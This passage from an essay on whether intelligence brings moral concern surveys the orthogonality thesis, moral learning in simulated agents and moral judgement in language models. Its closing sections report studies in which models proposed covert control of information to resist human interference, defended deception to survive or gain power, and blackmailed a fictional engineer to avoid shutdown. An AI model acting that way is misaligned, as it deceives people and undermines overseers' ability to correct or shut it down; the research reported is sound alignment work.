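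This reply is partly true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its fixation on paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so could never have had paperclips as its final goal. His argument therefore works for an agent with one fixed final goal, but leaves open whether learning machines will be like that. He doubts that humans have clear final goals, and thinks this is why we try out different aims and why others can influence us so easily. A machine with several conflicting goals might also revise them, though not necessarily for the better.

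Some philosophers think that reason itself supplies the motive to act morally. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, trace the idea back to Socrates, who argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. Kant based moral agency on rationality. More recently, Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued that moral reasons necessarily motivate any rational agent that recognises them. Alan Gewirth argued that any agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve its purposes, so it must claim a right to them and cannot consistently deny the same right to other agents. But a sand-counting machine could want freedom without claiming a *right* to it, and could then take away everyone else's freedom without contradicting itself.

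Dung examines another version of this idea. It assumes that moral realism is true, that an intelligent agent can discover the moral truths, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (*moral internalism*). Together, these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its opposite.

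Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a professor might write excellent papers on ethics without ever feeling inclined to act on them. They only deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what her papers recommend. Similarly, they can accept that a machine might declare killing wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, but they would deny that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Many internalists also make a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but a superintelligence might be neither.

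Bostrom makes a similar point about rationality, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man might still be brilliant at planning. If full rationality includes moral concern, then a sand-counting machine is not fully rational, but it could still outwit people who are. Bostrom accepts that it might also lack some faculty needed to understand morality completely. In that case, moral mistakes might reveal that a machine lacks moral concern, though perhaps only in unusual cases.

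### What the continuum thesis can keep

Most of the continuum thesis can survive if the orthogonality thesis is true, because its claims about mechanisms, development and standards of inquiry mainly concern how agents come to understand right and wrong. Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we cannot assume superintelligent machines would have only a primitive grasp of morality or of human instructions, because language models already show considerable moral understanding. This counts against scenarios in which a machine causes a disaster by taking a request too literally, but it does not rule out a machine that understands the request perfectly and pursues different goals.

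The claim about motivation could still be true of human beings. Given the emotions and tendencies humans are born with, every child might come to care about right and wrong through the same processes that make her care about anything else. The orthogonality thesis would not conflict with this, because it concerns all possible agents. But a defender of the continuum would have to give up the idea that these processes would produce moral concern in any intelligent learner, whatever it cared about at the start.

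### Why people expect clever machines to be good

Many people seem to expect moral concern to grow with intelligence. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total, most of them British. In one study, participants read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence. Participants expected the intelligent version of each to be more moral. In other studies, they read that a pill had made Tom far more intelligent, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI. They rated both as more moral than before, although the story mentioned no other change.

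The word "intelligence" could suggest sensitivity to other people, so Myers and Everett later defined it as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral understanding and moral motivation, which included wanting to help others and avoid harm. After the boost in intelligence, ratings of moral understanding rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose less, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants' trust in OmegaAI also rose by about two points, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

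In the last study, participants said directly how much they thought the boost would change the agent. They again expected both moral understanding and moral motivation to increase, this time by similar amounts for Tom and OmegaAI. They also expected both agents to become more trustworthy and more dangerous. The results for danger varied between studies, perhaps because a more intelligent agent seems better intentioned but also more capable of doing harm.

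These participants may still accept the orthogonality thesis. Someone can believe that a cruel genius is possible and still guess that a clever stranger is probably kind, especially if she knows nothing else about him. The studies also used short descriptions of imaginary agents, and people might judge a machine differently after working with it.

The guess may even be roughly right for today's AI systems, since more capable ones tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. But Myers and Everett attribute this mainly to deliberate and expensive safety training. A company could cut back on that training to keep up with its competitors, or release a powerful model without it, and the model's intelligence would then be a misleading sign of its morals. Voters and politicians who believe that machines become more moral simply by becoming more intelligent may see less need to insist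 on safety work.

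## How has moral learning been built into artificial agents?

If moral concern does not come automatically with intelligence, engineers who want a machine to have it must program it in or have the machine learn it. Researchers have mostly tried the second approach in small simulated worlds. They call the result an *artificial moral agent*, a machine that takes moral considerations into account in its decisions, whether or not it is conscious or responsible for what it does. These agents learn by general methods that also work for board games and robot arms, so anything moral they learn has to come from the rewards, corrections or companions someone chooses for them.

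### Educating a machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that engineers write a program that simulated a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain has little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets, which would make this *child machine* fairly easy to program. A teacher would reward and punish the machine to make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing thought the teacher would also need to give it instructions in some language, because rewards and punishments convey little information. He tried educating such a machine, but did not consider the experiment a success. Turing was writing about intelligence in general, but later designs for moral machines use both rewards and explicit corrections.

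The philosopher Paul Churchland later suggested that children learn to recognise cheating or cruelty much as a neural network learns to recognise faces. The network adjusts the strengths of its connections until different photographs of the same person produce similar activity. Churchland thought a moral education might leave the brain with a *prototype* of cheating or cruelty, formed from many examples. Children then judge new cases by their resemblance to the prototype, often without being able to state a rule. On this account, two people could agree on all the facts about an unpaid internship while one sees exploitation and the other sees an apprenticeship. This is a strong version of the continuum thesis about mechanisms, since it makes moral perception the same kind of skill as recognising faces.

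*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes how Marcello Guarini trained neural networks to classify cases as permissible or impermissible without giving them any principles. Such a network learns from examples that people have labelled, so it learns to agree with those people. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) points out that clear labels for moral behaviour are often impossible to get, because people disagree and their answers depend on the time and the context.

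In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen contrasted two ways of building moral agents. In *top-down* design, engineers choose an ethical theory or a list of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and write a program to apply it. In *bottom-up* design, the machine learns from experience in surroundings that favour good behaviour. Wallach and Allen expected machines to need elements of both.

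Rules are easier to inspect than learned habits, but they can conflict. Railton gives the example of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed basic duties but thought no strict rule could determine which was weightier in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide, but a top-down program does not have intuition.

### Babies, milk and fair offers

Bottom-up designers often use a *gridworld*, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. In an example from *AMULED*, a study of moral feedback for learning agents, the agent has to fetch milk as quickly as possible, with crying and sleeping babies along the way. An agent rewarded only for reaching the milk ignores them. If the researchers add a reward of 1 for passing a crying baby and −1 for passing a sleeping one, the agent learns to take account of both.

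The agent found a good route, but the researchers had already decided how it should treat babies when they set the two numbers. If they swapped the numbers, it would learn the opposite treatment just as readily. Setting the numbers by hand worked better here than the study's own method, which gets its feedback from language models, but hand-setting becomes difficult in more complicated tasks.

In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas proposes a gridworld in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. She models fair dealing with the ultimatum game, in which a player who dislikes the proposed split can reject it, leaving both players with nothing.

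A small version, with invented numbers, could work like this:

- The *state* is the agent's position and whether it is next to a partner with whom it can divide ten coins.
- The *actions* are moving one square or, next to a partner, offering between one and five coins.
- The *reward* is the number of coins the agent keeps, minus a penalty w for each coin of difference between the two shares. If the partner refuses, the reward is 0.

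| Coins offered | Chance of acceptance | Average reward if w = 0 | Average reward if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.2 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.9 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 95% | 5.7 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An agent rewarded only for money (w = 0) learns to offer four coins, because partners often refuse smaller offers. An agent with a penalty of 0.6 learns to offer five. Both offers are close to the average offer made by people in Western countries.

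The difference shows when partners can no longer refuse. The first agent offers one coin and keeps nine. The second still offers five, since keeping nine would earn it 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2, less than the 5 it gets from an even split. An agent with a penalty of 0.4 would offer half in the original game but only one coin in the new one, so its fairness depended on the partner's ability to punish it by refusing.

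Haas's proposal is theoretical, and she hopes it will help explain human morality as well as improve machines. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, she thinks the mind constantly assigns value to things, even when it decides where to look. It can assign value to food or fire, and to abstractions such as equality. If human morality depends on this process, an agent that learns from rewards might share it.

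Her standard of success is the *Moral Turing Test*, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its moral responses from a human's. This is a reasonable test of a model of human behaviour, but a weaker test of whether an agent values fairness, because an agent that values only money could also do well on it. Even in the example, the designer made equal shares matter to the fair agent by setting w. The agent did not discover that they matter, but learned what to offer as a result.

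### Virtue through practice

Aristotle thought people become brave by doing brave things, as they become good at the harp by playing it. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that this makes his ethics well suited to machine learning. They oppose adding an ethics module to a finished machine, because they think moral behaviour depends on the whole system, including how it perceives its surroundings. For example, when an elderly woman gets on a full bus, noticing that she needs a seat is harder than deciding to offer her one.

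They suggest that moral reward could come from other people's reactions, the machine's own reflection on what it has done, and the example of admirable people. To learn from examples, the machine could use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour. If a woman regularly gives up her seat to frail passengers, the machine might infer that she values their comfort above her own, and train itself to act on the same values.

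Berberich and Diepold propose recording how volunteers behave in many situations, and think people would behave better than usual because they knew they were being recorded. They also suggest that each culture could choose its exemplars democratically. The machine's morality would then depend on a vote, and a majority in a slave society might have chosen slaveholders. Having the machine reflect on its morality does not avoid this problem, because it needs some standard by which to criticise itself.

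Stenseke built virtuous agents in a simulation called BridgeWorld, which has a central island where 100 agents live and four outer islands, only one of which has food at any time. Agents cross bridges to look for food and have a 10% chance of falling into the water. They can ask each other where the food is, call for help if they fall in, and beg for food.

Each agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, which the program represents as numbers from −1 to +1. An agent tries to rescue a drowning agent if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, which also ranges from −1 to +1. If the current is 0.2, an agent with a courage of 0.3 will attempt a rescue, with a 40% chance of success. If it fails, both agents drown. After an attempt, the agent adjusts its courage by 0.1, up or down, depending on whether the attempt brought it closer to its goal.

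Stenseke calls this goal the agent's *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing, and varied it between experiments. Selfish agents aimed to protect themselves, others sought praise and avoided blame, and a third group had both selfish and selfless aims. In some experiments, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal. The table gives the death rate, which is the number of deaths per day divided by five, averaged over ten runs of 1,000 days.

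| Agents' goal | Learning from their own actions | Also copying exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Mixed selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| No goal or learning | 2.45 | not tested |

Selfish agents died faster when they copied exemplars. They chose the agents that were best at being selfish as their exemplars, so fewer of them rescued or fed one another.

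Agents that sought praise did only slightly better than agents that did not learn at all. Stenseke attributes this partly to recklessness. A rescue attempt either saves one life or loses one, so it makes sense only if it has a better than even chance of success. In BridgeWorld that means a courage of about 0, but praise for rescues pushed courage higher, so the agents learned to do what others admired even when more of them died as a result.

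Here the moral signal came from other agents, but Stenseke had programmed them to praise rescuing, sharing and telling the truth. He also decided in advance which virtue applied to each situation, so an agent never had to choose between honesty and kindness. He judged the results by the death rate, which the agents could not observe. He acknowledges that this measure would be hard to obtain in real life and that it leaves out values such as freedom and justice. The experiment does show that agents can develop stable dispositions through a general learning process, and that these dispositions can have consequences nobody intended.

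In *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up and attending closely to the human practices they will join. For example, a self-driving lorry and a robot that looks after children would need different virtues.

### Learning from a judge's reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) doubt that rewards are a good way to teach morality. Designers who use rewards must score how good an act is and weigh that score against the agent's other goals, and the agent cannot explain its choice. In their design, an ordinary reinforcement learner pursues its task while a *shield* blocks any action that conflicts with learned moral rules, each of which links a reason to a duty.

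Their example is a grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. The agent has to carry a package from the north shore to the south as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

The agent starts with no moral rules, and a *moral judge* tells it when it has done wrong and why. It could learn as follows:

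1. The agent ignores a drowning person. The judge says it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning, and the agent adds the rule "drowning → rescue".
2. It pushes someone off the bridge. The judge says it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, and it adds "person on bridge → wait".
3. Later, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent has to move south to attempt a rescue, but waiting rules that out. It has not learned which rule matters more, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks waiting. The shield blocks the move south, and the agent stands idle.
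4. The judge says it should have rescued the drowning person. The agent already has that rule, so it now ranks it above the rule it followed.
5. The next time the two rules conflict, it attempts the rescue.

This uses Turing's second channel, instruction, which conveys much more than a reward. The agent could have learned from a score of −1 that something was wrong, but not what it should have done or why. The agent can also apply its rules to arrangements of people it has not seen before.

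However, the lesson in step 4 is debatable, because the agent now pushes one person into the water to reach another. Many people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge in the trolley problem would refuse this too. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave open what is right in this situation and ask only that the agent's actions be justifiable. They distinguish actions supported by the reasons an agent *has* from actions supported by the reasons there really *are*. The shield can guarantee only the first kind of justification, while the second depends on the judge.

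Baum and colleagues have not yet tested the design. They plan to begin with an automatic judge that applies hand-coded rules, so the agent would only reconstruct a morality its designers had already specified. A human judge could teach it something the designers had not thought of, but might also be inconsistent. If she preferred rescuing one day and waiting the next, the agent would rank each rule above the other. Designers also have to tell the agent in advance which facts could matter morally and which moves count as a rescue. The agent learns which reasons call for which actions, but it does not have to notice for itself that a person in the water is in trouble.

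### A robot with something to lose

In 2016 Christian Balkenius, Lola Cañamero and colleagues proposed basing a robot's morality on values that arise from its own body. A robot needs to keep its battery charged and avoid damage, so some things are already good or bad for it. The researchers thought moral emotions develop and influence decisions much as other emotions do. A robot could acquire moral emotions by interacting with others and watching their reactions. To judge what others do, it would also have to understand their goals and work out who caused what. The team suggested that such robots might in time feel guilt, pride and compassion.

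This extends the continuum thesis to motivation. Suppose a robot is damaged in a fall and learns to avoid stairs because they now set off an internal alarm. Seeing another robot fall sets off the same alarm, so it learns not to push robots near stairs. But the alarm might only make it look away, as people who are distressed by someone's pain sometimes leave instead of helping. A robot that relies on its own bodily experience may also misjudge human needs, because a machine that runs on electricity has no experience of hunger.

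In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling suggest that an agent could use its companions' emotional reactions as a rough sign of whether its behaviour is acceptable, instead of building its own model. This would take less effort, but the agent would still be learning what people approve of.

In this design, engineers choose the robot's basic needs, experience turns them into more specific values, and other people supply much of the moral content. The proposal outlines the abilities a moral robot would need but does not show that a robot with them would care about anyone else.

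### Growing up among partners

Railton thinks machines should learn ethics more the way children do. He doubts that programming in principles or aligning machines with the values of the people they meet would be enough, because children do more than obey rules or copy adults. He says he is not an expert in building such systems, but suggests starting them off with a few general dispositions.

One is curiosity, a desire to learn for its own sake. When something unexpected happens, a curious machine examines it more closely instead of expecting less. The others are the default trust and readiness to cooperate that he sees in human infants.

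The machine would then spend a long time watching people and predicting what they will do, first over an instant, then a second, then a minute. To predict well over longer periods, it would have to work out what people want and believe. It could practise by making up stories about people and trying to convince a judge that a human had written them. Later it could work alongside people as an apprentice. A self-driving car might learn when to insist and when to give way by dealing with other drivers in a crowded car park at holiday time.

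Railton also wants machines to be uncertain about the goals people give them, so that they can stop and ask for advice if they see signs of harm. He compares this with children of three or four, who question an adult's rule when they think it is unfair.

Designers might have to give a machine some concern for others from the start, because predicting what people want would not by itself make it care about what they want. The machine could still have learned something moral, since human infants may also start with such concern.

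A better test is whether the learner can come to disagree with its teachers, as children do when they become vegetarians in families that eat meat. The agents described above could not do this. Baum's agent accepts every correction, and Stenseke's praise-seeking agents have no reason to do anything unpopular. Railton's machine might, if it cared about harm and could question its instructions, but nobody has built the machine he describes.

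### Many learners at once

Researchers have recently explored parts of Railton's idea, especially how cooperation develops, in groups of learning agents. They often give agents a built-in dislike of unequal rewards, which can encourage cooperation among identical agents but mislead agents whose abilities differ. For example, a fast agent may gather ten apples while a slow one gathers five, even if neither has been greedy or lazy.

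In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) present PriENE, a method that draws on several ethical principles instead of one. The principles can conflict. Suppose one way of sharing food gives two agents nine units and one unit, while another gives them four each. Maximising the total favours the first, and helping the worst-off favours the second. Using both principles makes it harder for an agent to overlook another that is hungry, but designers still have to choose the principles and decide how to combine them.

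*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) describes a doctoral project on agents that use reputation to decide whom to help. Third parties observe how an agent behaves and rate it according to a social norm. Suppose an agent gives up one unit of reward to help another, and the good reputation it earns raises its chance of later receiving help worth three units from 20% to 80%. The reputation is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units on average, so even a selfish agent gains by helping.

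This could allow cooperation to spread through large groups whose members rarely meet twice. But the agents learn whatever behavior the norm rewards. If observers give a bad reputation to anyone who helps an outcast, an agent that helps one loses both a unit and its good reputation, so it learns through the same process not to help outcasts.

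## What have language models learned about morality?

The simulated agents learned whatever their designers rewarded, but a language model acquires most of its knowledge without anyone choosing a moral reward for it. In *pretraining*, engineers give the model an enormous amount of text, and it adjusts billions of internal numbers, called *parameters*, to predict each word from the words before it. Whether the text is about chemistry, football or cruelty, the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is small when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls.

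Moral knowledge helps a language model predict text. A model can better continue the sentence "He apologised to his sister because he had" if it has learned what people apologise for. Engineers later shape the model's behaviour through *post-training*, for example by having it imitate good answers or by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Language models test the continuum thesis about mechanisms, because nobody built a moral faculty into them and whatever moral judgement they have comes from general learning. A nativist could answer that people wrote the training text, so the models may be copying the products of a human moral faculty. The models are also trained on far more language than any child hears, so their success does not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They can show what a general learner could extract from human language, but not how children learn.

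### Delphi

In 2021, predicting text did not seem to be enough for a model to learn morality. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. On new examples, Delphi gave the expected judgement 92.8% of the time, while GPT-3, then a leading general language model, did so 60.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues concluded that engineers had to teach machines morality explicitly, using "moral textbooks".

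Delphi handled small changes in wording well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a ball fine but throwing a meatball rude. Its answers also showed social biases and contradicted one another, and because it was trained to predict people's judgements, nothing in its training encouraged it to depart from them.

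The conclusion about textbooks did not last. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) observes that pretraining and ordinary post-training turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. GPT-3 lacked the post-training that teaches later models to answer questions, so it may have learned more about morality than its answers showed.

### Moral concepts inside the models

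Researchers can now look for such hidden knowledge directly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven models, before and after post-training, for five concerns from moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

While a model processes a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Yu and colleagues fed in about 200 short scenarios for each concern and then calculated, for care:

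v = average h for care scenarios − average h for other scenarios

Suppose a model represented each text with only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for care scenarios and (1, 1) for the others. The averages differ only in the first number, so a high first number would suggest that a text is about care. In a real model, v is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a text's position along it serves as a score for care.

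Yu and colleagues tested these scores on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models, pretraining alone had produced a usable direction for each of the five concerns. The baseline was breaches of social convention, so the models had also learned something like Turiel's distinction between hitting and wearing pyjamas to school. But the separation was often weak, and in the worst cases the scores sorted texts only slightly better than chance. Post-training changed these directions, for example making care easier to distinguish in one Llama model and all five concerns harder to distinguish in one Qwen model.

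The researchers also added multiples of v to a model's internal numbers while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of v moved the answers steadily towards the concern, and subtracting it moved them away. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it shows that the directions influence the model's answers, just as magnetic pulses showed that the temporoparietal junction influences human judgements of attempted harm.

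Yu and colleagues sorted their scenarios into five categories at the start, so finding five directions does not show that morality has five parts. This weakens their view that the results favour theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. The results are more relevant to nativism, the view that people are born with distinct moral systems. These models developed distinct internal components for different moral concerns through a general learning process, so distinct patterns in human brain scans are not good evidence for nativism.

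### Does moral performance rise with capability?

If moral judgement comes from general learning, better learners should be better at it. In 2024 that seemed true of moral knowledge but not of conduct. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, had an 82% correlation with general ability, about as high as the correlation between two competing American school mathematics tests. For a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give whatever answer a user prefers, the correlation was −67%, meaning that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

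The cousin who uses his understanding of people to shift blame would likewise score well on moral knowledge but badly on behaviour. The sycophancy result applied to the models of the time, and post-training can change it. The point about ETHICS is more lasting, because a high score on such a test may reflect little beyond general ability.

Newer tests assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show affection, and the user asks whether to force it down. Another model checks which criteria each answer meets. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did.

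Zhu and Lazar argue that the criteria were partly to blame. The experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but 44% of these were too specific. When Zhu and Lazar had two models rewrite the overly specific ones, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Small models did nearly as well as large ones. The higher scores do not prove that the answers were good, because more general criteria would raise the score of a poor answer too.

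In their other, more informative experiment, Zhu and Lazar gave models the same task as the experts, writing criteria for a good answer. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, and lists by four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%. But the small models had scored only 53% to 58% on their own open-ended answers, compared with 68% to 72% for the leading models. Small models seem to have learned most of the relevant considerations but make less use of them when answering. Zhu and Lazar suggest that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training affects how a model organises and applies it.

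Other researchers measure how closely a model agrees with people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. He calculated how much each model's choices depended on nine factors, such as the victims' age and number, and compared the results with 40 million human decisions from an earlier online experiment. The distance D between a model and the human average fell as its number of parameters S rose:

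D ∝ S^−0.10

A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to people's moral judgments, and halving the distance would take a thousandfold increase. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, although Takemoto had to use estimated sizes for some commercial models.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite trend. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong various acts were, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Most models judged breaches of care and fairness more severely than people did. They were less severe about breaches of authority, sanctity and loyalty. An example of disloyalty is an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad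 year.

Both results can be true. Takemoto's smallest models had fewer than a billion parameters and may have struggled with the task, whereas Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models. People might also agree with a model about which pedestrians to save but not about disloyal employees. Kirgis calls his findings preliminary, partly because he had only one human sample, and he could not tell whether pretraining or post-training caused the drift.

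*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model can match people's judgments of a basic case poorly and still shift its answers as they do when the details change. Some of the best models were also confident about cases that divided people.

These distances don't measure moral quality, since an eighteenth-century abolitionist would also have been far from the average of her society. A model that gives less weight to authority than most people do might have poor judgement, or it might have learned its values from unrepresentative texts or post-trainers. A few people might think it had improved on the average.

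### Do models go through Kohlberg's stages?

Children's moral reasoning changes over years, which raises the question of whether models show anything similar. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug. Three other models classified the answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human answers |
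|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Larger models scored slightly higher, but size accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

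Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*. They think post-training rewards talk of rights and dignity, so models learn to sound like mature moral thinkers without developing as people do. Pretraining may also contribute, since adults wrote most of the text and many were discussing these same dilemmas.

The comparison is weaker evidence about development than it first appears, because models of different sizes are finished products, like adults of different abilities. To look for stages, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during its training. Kasat and colleagues also count it as a flaw that the models reason at nearly the same stage about every dilemma, but Kohlberg expected people to reason fairly consistently too. The models that scored the answers had been through similar post-training, so they may have scored answers that mention principles too highly. Human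 scorers have not checked their results.

The most worrying finding is that some models gave principled justifications typical of stages 5 and 6, but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues associated with stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in three mid-sized models and smallest in two large ones trained to reason at length. If a model's reasons do not guide its choices, its explanations do not reliably predict what it will do. But this measure assigns stages to actions, whereas in Kohlberg's theory someone at any stage could decide either way about stealing the drug.

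### Training a model up the stages

In *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (2025), Taichiro Endo tried to raise GPT-4o to stage 6 of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. He had the model answer moral dilemmas, assess its answers against the stages, and improve them. He then trained it to imitate the improved answers and prefer them to the originals. After training, it reached stage 6 on new dilemmas.

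He also told the model to protect its own existence by any means and asked how it could eliminate human interference. Before training, its answer was to control information and act covertly. After training, its answer referred to coexistence and universal values but kept the same goal, with a gentler plan to make people see its existence as "natural and indispensable".

*Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (Endo, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 50 training dilemmas and three families of models. Human reviewers judged that every model's moral reasoning improved, and even a model with only 0.6 billion parameters rose from stage 4.5 to 5.8. Endo then gave the models 40 prompts that invited them to deceive people in order to survive or gain power.

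GPT-4o complied with 62.5% of the Japanese prompts before training and 12.5% afterwards. In English, the figure fell from 45% to 22.5%. But two Llama models still complied with 75% and 87.5% of the prompts after training, although their answers now resembled stage 6 reasoning. The rate for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, which could have been due to chance. Some of its answers defended deception as serving a higher ethical purpose.

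Endo suggests that the training affected GPT-4o more deeply. However, he trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and the other models by a method that leaves most of the original parameters unchanged, so the method, rather than the models, may explain the difference. The prompts also explicitly permitted deception, so the test partly measured obedience. Still, the Llama results are a clear example of moral reasoning improving while conduct stayed bad.

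### Does moral training carry over to new cases?

Moral learning should carry over to new cases: a child who has learned not to hit her brother should not need a separate lesson about her cousin. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested whether a model could apply a moral theory to cases it had not seen. In one case, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Another model had labelled killing him as the utilitarian choice and sparing him as the choice under both *deontology*, which judges acts by duties, and virtue ethics.

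An and Du trained a separate copy of a small model for each moral theory, using 119 cases on which the theories disagreed. Each copy gained 3 points for choosing what its theory recommended and lost 1 for choosing something else. It also gained up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. They then tested the copies on 50 other cases, without mentioning any theory.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score after training | Change |
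|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 | +0.757 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 | +0.450 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 | none |

The model made choices of the same kind in new cases, so it did not simply memorise its training cases. The scores for the three theories always add up to 1, and the formula that produces them magnifies differences, so a rise of 0.757 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 76 percentage points more often. An and Du also picked the best score from several points in the training, using the same 50 cases. All the cases came from one collection, so the experiment does not show whether the model would follow its theory when writing code or managing someone's email.

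*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider gap between training and test. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, Claude models and other companies' models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. The model's average rate of misconduct on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

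Training worked better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, which lowered the rate of misconduct on the test to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%, but training on cases so similar to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations.

The best results came from examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI itself faces no temptation and takes no action. Training on about 3 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was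 19%.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. It fits the contrast between scolding a child and explaining to her what was wrong. But Kutasov and colleagues cannot say exactly why the method works, and a low score on fictional tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

Reasons may help because examples alone never determine which lesson to draw, as with the girl told off for dropping litter. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave models documents about the values they were meant to have before training them on examples of good conduct. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been given first.

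Such documents do not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The texts about bad behaviour made the model worse on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The kind of text made little difference on realistic tests of conversation and independent work. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell why their results differed.

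Anthropic's researchers do not consider the problem solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on cases like the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They add that their audits cannot yet rule out that even Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic in some situations.

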